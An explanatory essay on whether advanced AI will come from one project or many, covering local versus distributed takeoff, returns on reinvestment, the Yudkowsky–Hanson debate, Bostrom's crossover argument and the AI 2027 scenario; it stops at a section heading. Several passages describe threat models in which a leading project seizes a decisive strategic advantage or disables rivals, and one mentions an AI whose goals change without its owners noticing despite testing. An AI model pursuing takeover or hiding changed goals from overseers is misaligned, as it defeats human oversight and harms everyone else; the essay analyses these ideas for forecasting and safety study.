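# Distributed and specialised development of AI: one project or many

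## What is being asked: one project or many, one system or many

Forecasters have long disagreed about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will come from one project or many. Some expect a single company or government programme to pull far ahead of everyone else, perhaps because its AI becomes good at improving itself. Others think capability builds up across an economy of developers, suppliers and users, so that nobody gets far ahead. Here, a project is an organisation, or a group under one command, that develops AI, and it may run many AI systems at once. A frontier developer is a project whose models are among the most capable at the time. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a local takeoff, one project gains most of the new capability and leaves the rest behind. In a distributed takeoff, capability grows across many projects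 that trade with and learn from one another.

The dispute combines three questions. The first is how many projects hold the leading capability. The second is whether that capability sits in one AI system or in many that work together. The third is whether the feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI runs inside a single project or through chipmakers, rivals, universities and customers. Answering one question does not settle the others. A single leading project could use many systems, and several rivals could each have a complete feedback loop of their own.

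### How developers build a leading model

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process that sets them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. They first gather text, images and other data from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. During pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. Developers then refine the base model,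 partly by training it further on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The research group Epoch AI estimated, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), that the training runs that produce finished models account for less than half of what developers spend on computing power for research and development. A rival who already knows which training method worked may therefore be able to avoid much of the expense.

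Developers turn an AI model into a product by combining it with other software to form a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other parts. Some of the extra software, called scaffolding, lets a model plan, keep notes and use tools such as a web browser. The result is an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Several agents that divide work, exchange messages or compete make up a multi-agent system.

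Computing power, or compute, is scarce, and who holds it affects how many projects can stay near the frontier. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the top frontier developers did not use most of the world's AI compute, but that their share could become much larger within a few years. If it did, their growth would depend more directly on how fast the world makes chips. Chips would be a bottleneck, limiting progress even if other inputs were plentiful.

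Knowledge is harder to keep from other projects than chips are. It spreads through publication, sale, staff moves, copying or theft, and knowledge that spreads this way is called spillover. One channel is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs to copy some of its ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used outputs from its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune its V3 model for about $10,000, excluding pretraining. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it can bring followers closer to the frontier but cannot advance the frontier by itself. Another channel is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed the best open-weight model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

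### Counting projects and counting systems

The number of leading projects and the number of systems can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Capability sits in one system | Capability sits in many systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One project leads** | A laboratory's single AI rewrites its own software and outgrows every rival | One company runs thousands of agents that divide its research among them |
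| **Many projects share the lead** | Several companies each offer one general model of similar ability | Agents from different makers hire one another for parts of a job |

The single self-improving machine is part of a scenario that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as an extremely local takeoff. In this scenario, the AI can spread onto more and more hardware and still act as a whole with coherent goals. The company with thousands of agents is also one project, even if its agents resemble a crowd.

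In late 2025, the market consisted roughly of several companies with one general model each. Bengio and colleagues list twelve language systems from twelve developers, including Claude, Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen and DeepSeek, though not all twelve were at the frontier. Calling each of these "one system" is partly a simplification, since a product such as ChatGPT contains several models.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), gives an example for the remaining cell. The paper considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a group of less capable agents working together. In the example, agent A is asked for a financial report and sends agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code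 to analyse the trends, and A assembles the result. None of the four could produce the report alone. Which cell the example belongs in depends on who owns the agents, which Tomašev and colleagues do not specify. If one company owns all four, this is one project with many systems.

AI systems are harder to count than companies. A thousand agents may all be copies of one base model, and they may coordinate so closely that an outsider should treat them as a single actor. Yudkowsky writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include such well-coordinated groups. A dispute over whether such a group is one system or many can be merely about words, but whether its parts share goals and whether engineers can improve or replace them separately are questions of fact.

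How many actors hold power at the highest level in the world is a separate question from how many AI projects or systems there are. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A project might create a singleton if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A democratic world republic would also be a singleton, and so would a world whose many cultures had converged on the same values, even with no project in the lead. Bostrom adds that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several independent actors hold comparable power.

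### Where the feedback runs

The British statistician I. J. Good described a feedback loop in AI development in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because better AI speeds up further improvement of AI.

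Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns on reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a system or project gets from using its present ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrates this with k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below one. In the first human-made pile to go critical, in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky expressly declines to argue from the analogy.

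Whether the answer is one project or many depends largely on where one draws the boundary before measuring k. If a company's AI makes its researchers faster, but each further gain also requires new chips from a supplier, data from customers and methods published by other laboratories, then k may be above one for the world as a whole but not for any single company. In Yudkowsky's extremely global takeoff, for example, AIs trade improvements freely, and the machine economy earns high returns that no single part of it could earn alone.

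The economist Robin Hanson imagined a company to illustrate the opposite case in a blog debate with Yudkowsky, which the two published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The company, UberTool Corp, picks a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

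Where the loop runs does not determine how many projects lead. Five companies could each run a closed loop at about the same pace, or one company could lead because it had bought most of the chips, even if the ideas it used came from everywhere. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) puts concentration and recursive self-improvement on separate axes when it sorts crisis scenarios. Its measure of concentration covers who can deploy or use a capability, which is different from who can build it, since a million customers may have access to a model that only one company could have made.

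### Why speed is a further question

Writers on AI takeoff often use speed as a proxy for concentration. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that a fast takeoff would put whoever has the first AI to take off in complete control, while a slow one would leave the outcome mostly to political and economic competition. But the usual definitions of speed don't specify how many projects share in the growth. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who expects a slow takeoff in that debate, defines it as world output doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (A doubling now takes about 25 years.) *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines slow takeoff as continuous, observable progress and fast takeoff as discontinuous gains that outpace outside observation.

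From the start, Hanson separated the pace of growth from the question of who benefits. He complained in 2008 that Yudkowsky had offered a theory of growth rates but nothing yet on "transition inequality", or how unevenly a new way of growing rewards those who take part in it. Hanson's list of what makes the best competitor much better than the next included the advantage from past wins, dependence on a few crucial design choices, and how much information leaks, but not the overall pace of growth. Yudkowsky replied that a better title for the list would have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

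A fast takeoff can be distributed across many AIs. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted a world economy that doubles every month to every year, much faster than in the past, with no single AI responsible for more than a small part of the progress. A slow takeoff can also end in monopoly. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 60 per cent a year and the other by 40, there is no abrupt jump in any single year, but after twenty years the first is about fourteen times the size of the second.

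The speed of progress affects concentration through the lag between leader and follower. If capability doubles every *d* months and a follower stays *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. With a lag of six and a half months, about the open-weight gap in cyber capability, the leader is about one and a half times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and about ninety times as capable if it doubles every month. This calculation makes the large assumption that the lag stays fixed in months. If copying speeds up along with everything else, the ratio need not change.

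### How the dispute developed

Good wrote in 1965 of a single first machine. Bostrom's note on the singleton, published in a journal in 2006, connected a decisive lead in technology with world power. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about locality on their blogs in late 2008 and debated live in 2011. The exchange was published as a book in 2013, with Yudkowsky's technical report at the end. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model of 2019 shifted attention from the number of projects to the number of systems. The question became more urgent again once AI began to do AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2030, and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) traced a path through recursive self-improvement step by step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* records that the scenario's authors have since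 moved their median estimates later, towards 2030. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that developers increasingly used general-purpose AI to speed up AI research itself.

### Three positions

Yudkowsky and, more guardedly, Bostrom hold that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, because a large enough lead in AI can help a project extend that lead. Hanson thinks there is only a small chance that this will happen, because progress comes mostly from many small innovations that spread. Drexler holds that advanced AI will more likely consist of many services working together, each with a bounded task, than of one general agent. Drexler's view concerns the number of systems, so it is compatible with either of the others. A single company might own all the services, for example.

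The sharpest disagreement is over returns on reinvestment inside one project. Yudkowsky leans towards a local takeoff mostly because he expects those returns to be large enough to outweigh his other uncertainties, so someone who expects modest returns has little reason to agree. A closely related disagreement is over whether AI improves in large or small steps. One basic discovery that multiplies ability could put its finder too far ahead for others to catch up, but Hanson thinks that most useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Such knowledge resembles cumulative culture, which grows over generations as people learn from others and add to what they learned.

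How long a lead lasts depends on spillover, the spread of advances from one project to others. The two sides disagree about whether rival AIs will be similar enough to exchange improvements, and whether their owners will gain more by selling an advance than by hiding it. Drexler's position depends more on modularity, the practice of building a system from parts that engineers can improve, replace and reuse separately. If specialised parts do most jobs better or more cheaply than one general model, capability will tend to be spread across many systems, whoever owns them.

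## The case that one project could pull far ahead

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky approaches the question of one project or many by asking why the leading economy isn't vastly ahead of the next one. If knowledge has increasing returns, so that people learn faster the more they know, the country with the most knowledge should pull further ahead every year. His explanation is that knowledge soon crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3, because China was catching up and could easily import what others had already worked out.

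Hominids, the group of apes that includes humans and their extinct relatives, pulled far ahead. The genetic changes that improved their brains never reached the chimpanzees, which fell further behind. Yudkowsky adds that if those genes had spread to other primates, hominids would not have got far ahead, even if better brains had made further improvement more valuable.

So a leader pulls ahead through feedback only if it keeps the gains to itself. The comparison doesn't show which of the two cases an AI project resembles, but a company leaks at least some of its gains, as a country does, when its engineers change jobs and its customers query its models. Researchers also disagree about how much of the human lead came from better brains and how much from people learning from one another.

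### Two extreme takeoffs

Yudkowsky describes two hypothetical takeoffs, one in which every condition favours a single project and one in which every condition favours the whole economy. As before, k is the return on reinvestment, and improvement becomes self-sustaining once k exceeds one.

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Exchange between AIs** | Designs differ so much that an AI learns more cheaply from raw data than from another AI | A few good techniques win out, and AIs are alike enough to trade knowledge and code |
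| **Secrecy** | Leading projects publish little | Selling an innovation to many AIs pays far better than keeping it, so few stay secret |
| **Number of projects** | Few leading projects | A great many |
| **Source of improvement** | The first AI to pass k = 1 does so through a basic algorithmic advance that no other project has | Each AI improves mainly through the work of other AIs and published research |
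| **Growth in size** | One AI can spread over more hardware and keep coherent goals | A large AI lacks the internal bandwidth to stay whole and splits into parts with their own goals |
| **Late stages** | Capability jumps near the end, turning a seven-day lead into a technological gulf | New technologies appear gradually in many places, and laggards catch up on cheap knowledge |
| **Outcome** | A singleton | Much trade and no global coordination |

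These conditions need not go together, as Yudkowsky points out, and the AI industry of 2026 mixes them. It has few leading developers, and they keep much of their research to themselves. But their models are similar enough that one company can distil another's.

Yudkowsky leans towards the local extreme mainly because of returns on reinvestment, which, if large enough, would outweigh everything else in the table. He illustrates this with a case he himself finds implausible, in which a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology within five seconds. The runner-up would be very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds, and the finder would have no reason to sell it. Even if a rival offered a billion dollars, the finder could gain far more by keeping the trick secret and using it. The commercial case for sharing an advance therefore fails once a project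 gains faster from using it than from selling it.

A lesser reason was the diversity of AI designs in 2013, which made improvements hard to exchange. He conceded some ground to Hanson on this point. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their makers shared algorithms, which helped persuade him that the global outcome was "not completely unthinkable". This reason is weaker now that leading developers train broadly similar models in broadly similar stages, so the case depends mainly on large returns.

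Yudkowsky expects large returns because an AI could reinvest its gains in its own intelligence. People have long reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing, but they could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Natural selection produced *Homo erectus* but did not use that species' intelligence to plan the next change to its DNA. An AI could immediately use each improvement to search for the next.

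How long the feedback loop takes also matters. In the Chicago pile, a small share of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the pile had reached its k of 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. By analogy, Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can improve itself quickly by rewriting its software or getting hold of existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories. This affects whether one project could pull ahead, because other organisations usually own the factories.

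### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the speed of improvement into an equation:

dI/dt = O / R

The left side is the rate at which a system's intelligence, I, increases. O is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further. The equation holds by definition, as Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a guide for a reading group on the book. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on how he expects O and R to change.

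He divides the effort by whether it comes from the system itself, the project's staff or the rest of the world. At first, people supply nearly all of it. The crossover is the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than the staff and the rest of the world combined. Beyond that point, each gain in capability directly increases the effort that goes into the next.

Bostrom gives the example of an AI that doubles in capability every 18 months under constant human effort. This requires recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, to fall as fast as capability rises. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way after the crossover, the point at which the AI itself begins to drive most of its improvement, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI becomes a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months of the crossover. He offers this as one of many possible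 paths.

Bostrom suggests three reasons why recalcitrance might stay low near human level: a project with human-level software could buy more computers, its AI could quickly read the whole internet, and a single missing insight might complete an otherwise finished system. Commenters on Grace's post doubted the first two, arguing that a project would already have used cheap hardware and free text on the way to human level. They were right about text, since developers now pretrain on material from across the internet long before a model matches people at most work. The single missing insight remains possible, but it gives no particular reason to expect low recalcitrance at human level.

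Grace herself doubts that the argument holds. She thinks its most controversial step is assuming that either progress will already be explosive before the crossover or the crossover is close. The crossover can be far away, as it is for Google. Suppose Google's search engine becomes 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5 per cent of their working time searching. Google then saves 0.05 per cent of its labour, so its next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, Google would have to supply most of what its own staff need to do their work.

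If a crossover comes, it can turn a modest lead into a large one. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. A six-month lead would not be unusual. Bostrom puts the gap between the first country and the second to develop a strategic technology at roughly one to sixty months, based on six twentieth-century cases that include the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile.

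### When a head start grows

A simplified version of Bostrom's equation separates head starts that grow from those that fade:

dI/dt = A·I^α

Here A sets the overall speed of improvement, and α (alpha) measures how strongly the rate of improvement depends on current capability. If an AI does all its own improving, α is 1 when recalcitrance is constant, 2 when it is inversely proportional to capability, and ½ when it rises with the square root of capability.

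Let A be 1 per year. The follower starts at I = 1, and the leader is on the same curve but a tenth of a year (about five weeks) ahead.

| α | Follower after *t* years | Leader after *t* years | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (1 + *t*/2)² | (1.05 + *t*/2)² | 1.10 at the start, 1.02 after ten years |
| 1 | e^*t* | e^(*t* + 0.1) | 1.11 throughout |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 1/(0.9 − *t*) | 1.11 at the start, 2 after 0.8 year, 11 after 0.89 year |

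In every row the leader's only advantage is that it started first, and it stays exactly five weeks ahead. How much the projects grow in five weeks depends on α. With α at ½, the absolute gap widens from about 0.1 to 0.6 over ten years, but both projects have grown so much by then that it hardly matters. With α at 1, the ratio between them never changes. With α at 2, the two projects stand at 5 and 10 after 0.8 years, and at about 9 and 100 after 0.89 years.

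In the formula, the leader's capability becomes infinite at 0.9 year. No real system will reach infinity, so an α of 2 can describe growth only up to some limit. Suppose the limit is 100. The leader reaches it after 0.89 year, and the follower catches up after 0.99. The leader is at least twice as capable as the follower for a little over nine weeks. Whether that leads to a lasting takeover depends on what the leader can do in that time that the follower cannot later undo.

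### Copying after a delay

So far the follower has worked alone. If it can instead copy everything the leader has after a fixed delay of D years, it is never worse off than the leader was D years earlier, so the leader's lead can't exceed D years. If the two projects would stay five weeks apart without copying, copying helps only when D is shorter than five weeks. Copying matters more when the leader has another advantage, such as more chips, that would otherwise steadily lengthen its lead.

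If α is above 1, even a short, fixed delay gives the leader a lead in capability that keeps growing, as a ratio, for as long as the curve lasts. With α at 1, the leader is at most e^(A·D) times as capable as the follower, which is about 1.05 times for A = 1 and a delay of 0.05 year. With α at 2 and A still 1, the leader's capability is 1/*s* and the follower's is 1/(*s* + D), where *s* is the time left before the leader's curve goes to infinity. The leader is therefore 1 + D/*s* times as capable. With the same delay of 0.05 year, that is 6 times when *s* is 0.01 year and 51 times when *s* is 0.001 year. Halving the delay roughly halves this ratio once it is large, but the ratio still grows.

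To hold the ratio down, the follower would have to shorten its copying delay in step with the time each doubling takes. That might happen if AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up research. Bostrom gives reasons to expect the opposite. A follower too far behind may not understand the leader's advances or have the equipment to use them. An AI's parts also need not have private interests, so a project made up mostly of AI would have fewer resentful employees for rivals to hire or bribe. These arguments concern a lead that is already large, and they don't explain how the leader keeps its secrets while people still run the project.

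### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

A project could be far ahead of its nearest rival and still be unable to dominate everyone else. The discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. An elevenfold lead over one competitor is small compared with these increases.

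Another participant objected that a project only needs to be stronger than whatever could stop it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and that it might steal resources instead of earning them. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. If change was not rapid, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

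A project therefore needs speed to turn a lead into dominance, because speed makes the capability gap large and leaves others little time to notice and respond. In Bostrom's scenario, the leading project secures its position by disabling its competitors while it still can.

### The company that automates its own research

The modern form of the argument replaces the single self-rewriting program with a company that runs many copies of an automated researcher. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 in the story, its algorithmic progress is 50% faster than it would be without AI. Its next major model, Agent-2, triples the pace, and the company decides not to release it.

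In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Even a company that can write any program at once must still wait for experiments and decide which ones to run. OpenBrain then trains its AI in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and interpreting them, to speed up progress further.

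OpenBrain gets ahead with a minority of the world's AI hardware. In the story's figures for 2026, it uses 6 of the 38 gigawatts of power that go to AI worldwide and spends $40 billion on compute. That budget is forty times the $1 billion in Christiano's exchange, so by the same rough calculation OpenBrain would need a 250-fold productivity gain instead of a 10,000-fold one.

The leading project's secrecy is far from perfect. Chinese spies have followed its research for years, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2 by taking about 4 per cent of the weights from each of some 25 servers. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours. It gives a rival the results of months of training, though the rival still has to get the model running well on fewer and older chips. The scenario therefore has a single leader but also a very large spillover, which makes the race much closer.

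Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains why the scenario has a single leader in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety. When the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed that something similar would continue. The companies looked closer by the time the scenario was published, but changing the story would have meant reworking all of it. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. He adds that the team could perhaps have foreseen this, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from a head start in using large amounts of compute, and compute was not going to stay concentrated. The single leader was therefore a starting assumption, so *AI 2027* gives no independent support for a local takeoff.

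Lifland still suspects that one company could pull far ahead late in a close race. In a fast takeoff, a two-month lead would mean a large gap in capability. A company with better AI would get more value from each chip, so it might be able to buy chips from its competitors. It could also use its AI to lobby the government to protect its lead. He presents this as an intuition that may be wrong. If he is right about the chips, trade would widen the gap between companies, whereas in Yudkowsky's global takeoff trade narrows it.

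### What the authors changed

The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* contained an error that is directly relevant to α. In the model, if AI doubled the speed of software research at a given moment, software progress would be twice as fast from then on. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so the same AI would achieve less later than it would today.

The newer model, as Lifland explains it to AXRP, allows for this with two quantities, M and β (beta). Software efficiency is how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. Each tenfold gain in efficiency improves the AI's research taste, which multiplies research effort by 10^M. Effort adds up into a stock of research, which the company must multiply by 10^β to gain another factor of ten in efficiency. A larger β therefore means that ideas are running out faster. In the simple case with a fixed supply of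 chips, growth becomes faster than exponential if M is greater than β.

This is the worked example in different notation. The research stock is proportional to E^β, where E is software efficiency, and it grows at a rate proportional to E^M. So dE/dt is proportional to E^(1 + M − β), which means α equals 1 + M − β. A head start, measured as a ratio, stays the same when M equals β, grows when M is greater, and shrinks when M is smaller.

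M and β are uncertain. The team estimates M from how much better the best researcher at an AI company is than the median one, and from how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other fields. They fit β to past AI progress. Measuring how much AI speeds up research inside companies could narrow both estimates.

Later revisions have changed the expected date and steepness separately. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. That is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put actual progress at about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. It also accounted for the time a company needs to train a model before it can benefit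 from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Training time slows the steepest part of the curve, where the leader gains nearly all of its margin in the worked example.

### What the argument needs

The argument depends most on returns inside the project. If the follower can copy everything after a fixed delay, the ratio between leader and follower keeps growing only if α is above 1 and stays there even as ideas become harder to find. A company could also build a large lead without explosive growth, by growing somewhat faster than its rivals for many years, but it would have to keep its secrets all that time while rivals hire its staff and study its products.

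The loop must also run mostly inside the project. If Hanson is right that progress depends on a large community, a leader that closed itself off would slow down. Copying must speed up less than research does, and the leader must protect its weights, since one theft can erase its head start. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader must also take some action with lasting effects before the others reach the same limit.

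The argument applies equally to one large system and to 200,000 well-coordinated copies under one company's control. A secret breakthrough would help the leader but isn't necessary. In the worked example, the leader has no better ideas than the follower, and its only advantage is a five-week head start.

The argument also doesn't require a machine as capable as the one Good described, which Yudkowsky thinks is far more than an intelligence explosion needs. He suggests that the most it would need in practice is an AI equivalent to the mathematician John von Neumann working on computer science, with many copies running at high speed. He argues that if that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. He guesses that an intelligence explosion would start well below that level, with an AI that might be very good at computer science but still poor at persuading people.

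## The case that no project can outrun the rest of the world

Hanson's case against a local takeoff starts from the division of labour. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that people who expect dramatic technological change also tend to expect too much self-sufficiency, or autarky. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used. A modern town depends on parts, materials and knowledge from all over the world, and this specialisation has made people far richer. Hanson thinks that human intuition is still suited to small groups, so people too easily imagine a space colony or a machine that can do without everyone else.

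One of Hanson's examples was a "local singularity", his term at the time for something close to a local takeoff. It would require a field whose progress depended only on its own advances, and those advances alone would have to be enough to take over the world. He knew of no technology like that. Chip design, for example, keeps getting harder, and it keeps advancing because a richer world can spend more on it.

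Hanson does expect the world economy as a whole to grow much faster, as he did in his debate with Yudkowsky. In *AI risk again* (Hanson, 2023), he writes that the transition to faster growth will likely come in the next few centuries and last about a decade, and that AI is the most likely cause.

### Many tasks and many parts

Hanson made the argument most fully in 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. Each task draws on many modules, which are specialised parts that each do a piece of the work. Evolution gave the human brain a large stock of good modules, and programmers have spent more than seventy years building a stock for computers. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of them. To become much better across the whole range, it would need better versions of a great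 many, so a project could not make its AI much more intelligent by improving any one module.

One objection is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which might point to a single underlying ingredient. Hanson replies that this would happen even if the modules varied independently, as long as each task used many of them. Suppose a mind has 100 equally important modules and two tasks each use 60 of them, picked at random. The tasks will share about 36, so scores on the two will have a correlation of about 0.6, even though no module affects any other.

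A breakthrough in one part usually does little for the whole. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson points out that a tractor can have thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one makes the tractor only slightly better, and further improvements to that part help less and less. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he told AI Impacts that, similarly, a few tools in industry, education and research are very general, but most of the total value lies in the many specific ones. He sees no reason for intelligence to be different.

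Hanson compares the lone AI project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. The blacksmith might imagine forging an industry himself and using it to rule his town. But industry needed thousands of inventions, and it exists in thousands of places and takes thousands of people to run.

General-purpose models weaken this part of the argument. One training process now gives a model ability at many tasks, so a better process can improve all of them at once. Hanson worked in AI research for nine years, until the mid-1990s, and says he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. The transformer, the network architecture behind today's language models, did make a huge difference, so Hanson was wrong about how much one idea could do. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*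 (Epoch AI, 2026) includes it among the innovations that led to much better models in image generation, biology and robotics as well. But Google researchers published the design in 2017 and their rivals built on it, which is how Hanson expects ideas to spread.

### What a small project would have to do

Hanson next argues that a team that improves a piece of software usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets others use the improvement. If better software makes it easier to write more software, it does so for every team that has it. A project could keep its improvements to itself, but it would lose the income from selling them. So Hanson asks how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can.

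*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's description of the scenario he rejects. In this scenario, a single AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. They find a powerful new AI design, use it to find several related innovations, and within days to months become better than the rest of the world combined at innovation or theft. Hanson says this reminds him of a comic-book plot about a super-villain.

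How hard it would be for a project to outrun the rest of the world depends on its share *s* of the world's innovative effort in AI. To match everyone else's combined output on its own, it must get (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much out of each unit of effort as they do. If it instead uses everything the others publish and hides its own results, it can advance 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as they do without being any more productive.

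| Project's share of world effort | Productivity needed to match everyone else alone | Extra speed if it reads others' work and hides its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 times theirs | 0.01% |
| 1% | 99 times | 1% |
| 10% | 9 times | 11% |
| 15% | 5.7 times | 18% |
| 50% | equal | 100% |

The last column shows a gap in Hanson's argument. A project can lead the world without out-innovating it if it keeps its own advances secret while using everyone else's. The advantage is negligible for the tiny project he had in mind and modest for a project with 15 per cent. If everyone else's AI doubled in capability every year, the larger project's AI would be about 1.8 times as capable as theirs after five years of perfect secrecy.

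In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson uses Douglas Engelbart's team as his historical example of a small team with a good feedback loop. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart had understood what computers could do long before most people, and his team worked on this loop for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better tools didn't improve the team's brains.

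Hanson also looks at the three largest jumps in the growth rate, which came with humans, farming and industry. In his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution but still needed the rest of the economy. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and half from their neighbours copying them. Only early humans displaced nearly all their competitors, which Hanson attributes to how little the groups could share. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects were more like species than trading economies, but his argument relied on AI designs being diverse, and they have since become less so.

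### How many unlikely things have to happen

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AIs, with the best AI in each area having rivals of similar ability. He puts the probability of an AI suddenly becoming far more powerful and turning against people at much less than 1 per cent, because the scenario needs too many unlikely things to be true together. Very large technical steps are rare, as are technologies that improve many abilities at once and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three features should be rarer still.

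How much rarer the combination is depends on whether the features tend to occur together. If each appeared in one important technology in ten, independently of the others, all three would appear together in one in a thousand. But a method that improves the process of learning itself might be both a large step and a broad one. If half of all large steps were broad, one technology in two hundred would have all three features. Secrecy may also go with the other two, since a company has more reason to guard a discovery with large and broad effects. *Contra Hanson on AI risk*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the whole approach. It argues from what AI designs are possible, including some that could easily plan effective strategies, instead of from how often past technologies behaved in a similar way.

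Hanson's estimate of below 1 per cent is also for a scenario that requires much more than a local takeoff. In it, the AI becomes an agent with its own plans, its goals change radically, and its owners don't notice despite heavy testing. One company could pull far ahead without any of this, with an AI that remained an obedient tool. A local takeoff must therefore be at least as likely as Hanson's scenario, and it could be much more likely.

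### Hall's calculation: earn money and buy improvements

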